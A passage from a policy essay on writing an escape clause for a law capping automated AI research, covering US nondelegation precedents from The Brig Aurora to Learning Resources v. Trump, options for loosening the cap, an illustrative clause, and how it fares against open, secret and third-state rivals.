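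Presidents had far less discretion when the event was public. President Clinton sanctioned India two days after its first nuclear tests of May 1998, as a different law required. Within months, Congress began giving him the power to waive the sanctions.

A president deciding whether Country B had nearly caught up would, like Reagan, have secret evidence and a strong preference about the answer. The president could declare that the trigger had occurred because they wanted to race, or keep denying it year after year because they valued the cap. A narrow factual question helps only if someone other than the president answers it first, in public.

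### Why American courts accept such findings

For more than 200 years, the Supreme Court has rejected arguments that Congress gives away its lawmaking power when a law's effect depends on a president's finding. Opponents of an escape clause could make the same argument about a finding on China that suspends an American law, because the Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress.

The Supreme Court first ruled on this kind of clause in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In 1810, President Madison had proclaimed that France had revoked Napoleon's decrees against neutral trade, and this finding revived an expired ban on British goods. Officials at New Orleans then seized the British cargo of a ship called the *Aurora*. The owner argued that Congress could not let a presidential proclamation revive a law, but the Court held that Congress could revive a law conditionally as well as outright.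 The ruling left Madison's finding in force even though it was false, so a clause can be constitutional and still take effect because of a mistake.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter free of duty. The president had to end that privilege for any country whose own duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court upheld the law because Congress had already fixed the duties that would apply, and the president only found the fact that brought them into force. The opinion also famously states that Congress cannot delegate legislative power to the president, a statement that Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* uses as an epigraph.

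In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust a tariff, within limits, to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate a decision if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

Courts still apply that test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices used it to uphold a charge on telephone companies, although Congress had set no figure and required only that the money be "sufficient" for the programmes it paid for. The Court noted that only two statutes have ever failed the test, both in 1935. A clause with a named rival and a lead measured in months would give far more guidance than many laws that have passed the test. The legal blog Notice & Comment concluded that the Court was losing interest in a stricter rule.

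Even the stricter rule would probably allow the clause. In *Gundy v. United States*, Gorsuch (2019), joined by two other justices, argued that the Court had let Congress give away too much of its power. But according to SCOTUSblog's summary of his opinion, Congress may still write a rule and let officials find the facts that determine whether it applies.

In the most relevant recent case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court in February ended two sets of tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The Court held that the law does not authorize any tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts observed that when Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses explicit words and strict limits. For example, one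 law allows a surcharge of at most 15% for 150 days.

For an AI cap, this suggests that Congress should explicitly state the release power and its limits in the law, and that a president would struggle to find such a power in a vague emergency law. The second conclusion is less certain because only two justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion that required clear wording for extraordinary powers, while three others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in the 2025 case that the clear-wording requirement should not apply to national security, where he thinks Congress usually means to give presidents discretion.

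Justices on both sides of the tariff case pointed to old laws whose effect depended on foreign conduct. Justice Gorsuch cited an 1815 act that repealed certain duties whenever the president was "satisfied" that the other country had abolished its own. Justice Thomas, in dissent, cited acts of 1799 and 1800 that let the president lift a ban on trade with France and later reimpose it. Those two acts are useful precedents for a research cap that can be lifted and later reimposed.

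All these laws dealt with foreign trade, however, and a cap would govern research inside the United States. Thomas believes that Congress may delegate its trade powers freely, but not the power to make rules that take away people's liberty or property. He could therefore object to delegating power over a cap enforced by fines. Because restoring the cap takes something from companies and lifting it does not, the safest wording would have Congress itself set the restored cap and its return date, leaving the president only the finding that suspends it.

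The commission raises a separate problem. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that there are serious constitutional doubts about giving broad powers to agencies whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. An advisory commission would avoid those doubts. In the telephone case, the Supreme Court let a private company prepare the figures behind the charge because a government agency had the final say, even if it seldom changed them.

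### How far to loosen the cap

The law must also specify how much of the cap to lift, whoever makes the finding. Full repeal is the simplest option and suits a legislature that adopted the cap only as a bargaining move. But it lets companies go well beyond the rival, and restoring the cap would take a new law.

The alternatives are easier to compare with invented numbers. Suppose the cap holds Country A's companies to half of Country B's speed. Their lead, measured in months of Country B's progress, then shrinks by half a month every month. The clause applies once the lead drops below six months, but officials need two months to make that finding, so the lead is five months when the release begins.

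Under a matching step, like the one in the naval treaties of the 1930s, Country A raises its cap until its companies move as fast as Country B's. Country A's lead then stays at five months and never climbs back above the trigger, so the tighter cap never returns.

To rebuild the lead, Country A has to move faster than Country B. At one and a half times Country B's speed, it would gain three months in half a year and reach a lead of eight months. The cap would then return. After four months the lead would shrink to six months, and another finding would take two more months. Country A would therefore spend half of every year under the cap and the other half racing.

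Country A's average speed over that year would equal Country B's. The same is true of any clause that holds a lead steady over time, whether Country A matches its rival's speed throughout or works in bursts. Such a clause slows Country A below its rival only while Country A is using up the lead it had at the start. After that, Country B sets the average pace, and Country A can choose only between steady research and alternating periods of restraint and hurry. Steady matching looks safer, since hurried companies cut corners, but it requires officials to know Country B's speed. A release with an end date requires them only to check the lead every few months.

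A release can instead cover only some kinds of work. Country A might let AI systems run research on repairing software flaws or detecting engineered viruses, and keep the cap on everything else. This suits a government that fears attack more than losing the lead. But a model that is very good at finding flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, and companies would have an incentive to describe ordinary research as defensive. Country A could also release any kind of work as long as government inspectors watched it. That would preserve human oversight, but the inspectors would have to understand experiments that few people outside the companies can follow.

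A waiver with an end date limits how long a mistake lasts if renewal is not automatic. Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 law are still running, including the first, declared over four decades ago during the Iranian hostage crisis. The president renews them, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to stop one.

In Pakistan's case, by contrast, Congress could bargain over aid because one waiver would lapse without its vote. It could not stop Reagan from certifying Pakistan under the Pressler Amendment, but an older law also barred aid because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Congress had waived that law for five years. After Pervez's arrest, Congress let the waiver run out, which temporarily halted new aid commitments. Reagan asked for six more years, and Congress gave him two and a half.

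### An illustrative clause

The example clause below, for Country A's cap, uses invented numbers. A commission finds the facts, the president chooses the response, and the legislature controls long releases.

1. **Rival.** Only the conduct of Country B counts, including work that its companies do in other countries. The legislature may add a country by passing a law.
2. **Trigger.** Country A's lead over Country B has fallen below six months. The law names the tests, the models to compare and the way to turn scores into months.
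3. **Evidence.** Two independent kinds of evidence must support the finding, such as tests of released models and intelligence about unreleased ones. Two agencies reading the same intercepted message count as one.
4. **Finding.** An expert commission reports within 45 days of a request. The president accepts or rejects its finding by day 60 and publishes the reasons for any rejection. If nobody acts, the cap stays.
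5. **Emergency route.** The president may release work at once, or against the commission's finding, but only once a year. That release ends after 30 days unless the commission confirms it or the legislature votes to continue it.
6. **Other responses first.** The president must state what the government has done to tighten export controls, stop theft and offer Country B equal limits, and why this will not restore the lead in time.
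7. **Release.** The cap rises only as far as needed to bring the lead back to eight months. Inspections and reporting continue.
8. **Expiry.** The original cap returns after 180 days. One renewal requires a new finding, and any further renewal requires a vote of the legislature.
9. **Public summary.** The government publishes the finding, the kinds of evidence behind it and any dissent by commission members. The legislature receives a classified version.

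The last rule is based on a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists to require both a public and a secret report to Congress with every certificate for a new nuclear test.

The alternative is a single line, modelled on the American nuclear-testing law: "The cap ends if a foreign state continues automated AI research." The two versions give different results in three situations.

| Situation | One-line clause | Illustrative clause |
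|---|---|---|
| Country B continues openly but is a year behind | The cap ends at once | The cap stays for about 14 months before a first release |
| Country B may have a secret programme | The cap ends on suspicion or survives indefinitely, depending on who reads the evidence | The cap stays without a second kind of evidence, apart from one 30-day emergency release |
| Country C, a small third state, starts automated research | The cap ends for every company | The cap stays unless the legislature adds Country C |

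#### A rival that continues openly, a year behind

The one-line clause ends the cap on its first day. Under the longer clause, Country A's lead falls from twelve months to six in a year if the cap halves its speed, and the finding takes two more months.

That result depends on the starting point. If the lead is eight months, as the US government's testing centre estimated, an American cap with the same terms would reach its trigger in four months and its first release in six. If the lead is four months, as Epoch AI estimated, the clause would trigger on the day the law took effect. A lower threshold would make the cap last longer but leave a smaller lead when the release began.

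The trigger also doesn't depend on how carefully Country B works, so a rival with strict human oversight would end the cap just as soon as a reckless one. A test of carelessness would fix that, but it would require evidence from inside Country B's laboratories.

#### A suspected secret programme

Suppose one well-placed informant reports that Country B is automating its research in a hidden data centre. Under the one-line clause, one president could end the cap that afternoon without having to publish anything, while another could dismiss the same report. Under the longer clause, the commission would look for a different kind of evidence, and the cap would stay if it found none.

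The longer clause is weakest when a rival hides its best models. If Country B's hidden models are four months ahead of its public ones, an official lead of nine months is really five, and the cap stays when it should already have loosened. Someone who thinks rival dominance would be far worse than losing control of AI could reasonably accept more false alarms and require only one kind of evidence.

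The emergency route covers part of the gap, but it is also the easiest part to abuse. A president could use the month to start training a large model and then argue that stopping halfway would be wasteful. The public summary would restrain this only if it included enough information for outsiders to judge, and a government protecting an informant will want to disclose very little.

#### A small third state

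Under the one-line clause, Country C could end Country A's cap with one modest laboratory, much as India's tests lifted the American ban on nuclear testing in 1998. Country C would not trigger the longer clause, because it is not a named rival. Releasing the cap would do little about the danger from Country C. An accident there would be just as likely, and a small laboratory far behind the frontier would not threaten anyone's lead.

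The risk is that Country C grows by stealing a leading model or attracting researchers and money from a country with a cap. Ball asks whether a pause would require the United States to stop its investors from funding laboratories abroad and to take away researchers' passports so they could not join those laboratories. He notes that such measures are typical of autocracies. The illustrative clause contains neither measure, so some of Country A's own researchers could end up in Country C. The legislature would also have to notice Country C's progress and pass a law before that progress counted.

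#### Weak points in every case

Several weaknesses are domestic. Officials could meet the duty to try other responses first with a paragraph of standard text, as often happens with duties to give reasons. Companies will prepare for each release, so a cap that returns every 180 days may mostly change when they run their largest experiments. The numbers would also come from bargaining, and a legislature could amend the trigger if it found it inconvenient.

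A president who liked the cap could disable the commission by leaving its seats empty. Without a finding from the commission, the only release left would be the 30-day one, unless the legislature voted for more. The United States did something similar to the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments. Country A's law could let members serve until their successors take office. That would keep the commission working, but a president could still choose successors who already agreed with him.
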